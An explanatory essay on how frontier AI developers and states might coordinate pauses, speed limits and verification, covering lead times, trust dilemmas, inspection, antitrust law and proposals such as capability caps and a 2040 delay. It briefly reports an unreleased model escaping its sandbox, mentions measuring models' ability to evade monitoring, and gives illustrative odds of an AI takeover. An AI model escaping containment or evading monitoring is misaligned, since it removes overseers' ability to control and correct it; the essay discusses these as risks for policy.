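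Given today's most likely lags, a leading American developer that stopped for six months while everyone else carried on would fall about four months behind its closest American rival and one month behind the best Chinese developer. A developer with a one-year lead could stop for just as long and still be six months ahead. But in the earlier example, where an attack takes four months and a defence takes two, a six-month lead is more than enough to dominate the runner-up, so the leader could choose to use its lead for conquest instead of caution.

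Developers hurry because they hope to gain a lead or fear losing one, not just because they are close. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately are always level, and they slow down because none of them can get ahead. If two rivals stopped for the same six months, neither would fall behind the other, but each would have to know that the other had really stopped.

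## Agreements among developers who are nearly level

A developer with a two-month lead can stop work for two months before its closest rival catches up. Its lead lasts longer if it slows down instead of stopping. When the leader works at a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. At half speed, a two-month lead lasts four months. The leader makes only two months' worth of progress in that time, so it has given up as much as if it had stopped for two.

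Anthropic's recent delay was short enough to fit within this limit. It put off pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Pretraining is the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI later disclosed a pause in September, which it said had made it lose ground to competitors. These delays don't show how long either company would wait if a rival were about to overtake it.

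A rival could take longer to catch up than its lag suggests, because a follower often learns from the leader's work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. The two estimates imply that Chinese developers would progress at roughly half their present pace if they had nothing new to copy.

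*America First*, an online essay, suggests that American companies might slow all frontier AI development without a treaty. It describes this idea as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones. It also credits Chinese teams with techniques that American laboratories now use, so those teams would presumably keep making some progress on their own.

### Who has to agree

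A longer delay needs more parties. A group of developers can wait only as long as the closest developer outside the group needs to catch up. With the most likely lags for December 2026, the requirements look roughly like this:

| Length of the delay | Who has to stop |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | The leader |
| 2 to 5 months | All the leading American developers |
| 5 to 12 months | Chinese developers too, unless they depend heavily on American models |
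| 1 to 3 years | American and Chinese developers |
| 10 years | Anyone who could buy enough chips |

The last row covers so many people because training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A ban on research into better methods would slow this decline, but chips would probably still improve.

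Developers who are nearly level can reach an agreement more easily than developers who are years apart, since nobody has to give up a large lead. They may still disagree about its form. Suppose one developer is two months ahead. A six-month pause for everyone would preserve that lead, but a cap on capability would erase it, because the leader would have to wait at the cap while its rival caught up. We should therefore expect leaders to prefer pauses and followers to prefer caps. Anthropic and OpenAI might find it easier to settle on a rule because neither can be sure who is ahead.

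### Two kinds of dilemma

Even if both sides want an agreement, each may be tempted to break it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this temptation is weaker than people think. They consider a race between the United States and China, and for the sake of argument they accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

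They describe the result as a trust dilemma. The table uses their numbers and gives the value of each outcome to one side.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

Here you should race only if you expect your rival to. To turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, we need to change only one number, the value of racing alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
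|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 12 | 1 |

Now racing pays better whatever your rival does, so a promise to hold back is hard to believe.

Katzke and Futerman assign a low value to racing alone because they think a state would have to survive three dangers to benefit from it. Its rival might attack its data centres before the project was complete. An AI able to defeat every army would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. And the few people in charge of such an AI could overthrow their own government.

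They also argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, and their table supports this. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

But in another example in the same paper, an agreement would require far more trust. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China wouldn't build one.

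The two results differ because the table makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race, while the example makes it as bad as losing control. A decisive military advantage makes being left behind worse as well as making a race more dangerous. So the assumptions behind racing make mutual restraint attractive, as Katzke and Futerman claim, but they don't make it easy for either state to trust the other to hold back. How much trust a state needs depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project is. If the United States put its chance of losing control at 50 per cent, it would need only 50 per cent confidence in China.

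The argument also doesn't apply to a state that wants domination for its own sake. Companies are probably in a situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma than states are, because a lead of a few months can attract customers even if it is far too short to win a war.

### Promises and mergers

OpenAI made the best-known promise of restraint in its 2018 charter. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that this might apply when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

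The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but the promise has had no visible effect on its competition with Anthropic, despite forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. The promise suits a race with a clear leader. When two companies are two months apart, both are about equally close to success, and it isn't obvious which should stop. OpenAI also gets to judge whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help.

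Other promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a rule protects a company from falling behind a careless rival, but if every company had one, a single careless release could weaken everyone's safeguards. A promise to slow down if others do has the opposite effect, and in a trust dilemma it can be enough to persuade the other side to slow down too. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use such promises to reduce risk step by step once they all trusted the same outside assessments, but warns that any one of them could restart the race.

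Two companies could also merge. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged while every other developer was at least five months behind, they could pause for five months rather than two. But they might instead use their combined chips and methods to get further ahead, and the merger would concentrate power.

### Showing rivals where you stand

Some agreements start with an exchange of information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November, gives figures on how well the company's successive models predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance every time has a perplexity of 8. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

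The figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A competitor can make the same calculation. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

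Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, writing that he was "responding in kind". The next day, the two companies released a joint statement on their cryptographic findings, which shows that they can also coordinate what they withhold.

The loss figures don't show who is ahead, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code. Outsiders can't check the results or run the same test on another company's models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test.

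### Checking that a rival has stopped

If developers are nearly level, a small amount of cheating can change who leads. Suppose AI has made research four times as fast, and one company secretly carries on while the others pause. That company gains a year of ordinary progress if inspectors take three months to notice, and about a month if they take one week.

*The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets as well. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart, and when the technology is not yet part of the wider economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project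 would meet both, partly because satellites could see the enormous data centres it would need.

They admit that this would change if training took much less computing power or could be spread over many sites. Kaplan's figures make that a serious concern, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less computing power than outsiders had thought. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

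Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same kind of access as employees would check the split. Companies would have to publish most of their safety research, so any company that passed off other work as safety research would be giving it to competitors. An agreement between states would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor data-centre networks, and a way to find undeclared computers.

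Anthropic has already accepted part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures the evaluators would monitor, including how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

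In METR's study of Anthropic, the company could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered. This lets a company keep its secrets without hiding that it has them. However, readers have to trust METR, which a Chinese competitor might refuse to do.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. America's Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors who jointly limit what they sell.

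Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be holding back a danger, but both cases involve competitors agreeing to limit technical progress.

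Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A law requiring every company to slow down would remove most of the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. America's Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Without such help, each company can set and publish its own limit. This is legally safer than negotiating one, though a court may still infer a secret agreement from the companies' behaviour.

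### Caps on capability

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan: outside evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

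In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. An equal pause would indeed preserve any lead Anthropic has, but a cap would not, so a leader's willingness to accept a cap is a useful test of whether it wants more than to protect its position.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as confidence in safety grows. According to 凤凰网科技, they did not explain who would enforce it. In Pachocki's more concrete version, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI to a specified standard.

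Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects to relying on loss, because it misses what models learn after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

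Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people didn't intend.

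He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The main difficulty is that all three are harder to measure than loss. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the company could be well under a limit of 2 or well over it.

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal despite its faults, but they want it to restrict the discovery of better methods as well. Otherwise companies would build up a stock of improvements they weren't allowed to use. If they discovered a year's worth during the delay and a training run took three months, a company that broke the agreement could make a year of progress in three months. Its rivals could do the same but would start later.

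#### Limits on automated research

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research most. It would work less well if only one country adopted it. If only the United States did, a Chinese developer five months behind could use its newest model for research, while American companies would have to use models four months less advanced than that one.

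The project's preferred rule limits risk directly. In its example, independent assessors allow each of three companies to run a 1 per cent monthly risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Over 17 months the combined risk would be about 40 per cent, compared with an assumed 75 per cent for a takeoff at full speed. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within 1 per cent. A government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

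### Relying on chips instead of months

Avi Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which Forethought's *Our research* summarizes, that the United States could probably let its lead over China disappear and win it back later because it has far more computing power. He estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power, somewhat more than the seven-to-one ratio implied by Epoch AI's figures for each country's share. He expects this advantage to give the US faster research and far more AI workers as AI takes over research.

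Under Cotra's formula, where labour and computing power matter equally, nine times the chips makes research three times as fast if the two countries have equally good human researchers. If AI does all the research, it becomes nine times as fast. Suppose a pause leaves the United States six months behind:

| American advantage in chips | Catching up with human researchers | Catching up with fully automated research |
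|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 to 1 | 14 months | 6 months |

The lower row shows why Parrack worries most about pausing while export controls fail. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected those controls to widen the gap in AI capability, because computing power helps a country run experiments, train models and use them.

The main reason for doubt is that, by the same formula, the United States should already be pulling away from China quickly, but China's lag has hardly grown recently. China could also fully automate its research during the pause, and its progress would then speed up sharply before American companies had restarted.

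### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project published the most ambitious proposal in July 2026. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among all major powers that includes what it calls a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would advance slowly, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants them to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model.

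Such openness would make cheating easier to spot and prevent any one company from gaining a secret lead. It would also help everyone outside the agreement catch up, so more countries would have to join. A long delay could also leave large numbers of chips idle, and their owners could use them all at once if the deal collapsed. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent against this.

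The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that had only recently come round to AI safety. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders may not listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending what would work.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is pursuing a more modest agreement. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

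The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover the countries that would have to join a delay of more than a year. But the topics announced so far don't include a limit on AI capabilities or on how fast they may advance. Shared rules on disclosure and outside checks could help states verify a later slowdown, though the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers in the same year that Britain holds the G20 presidency.
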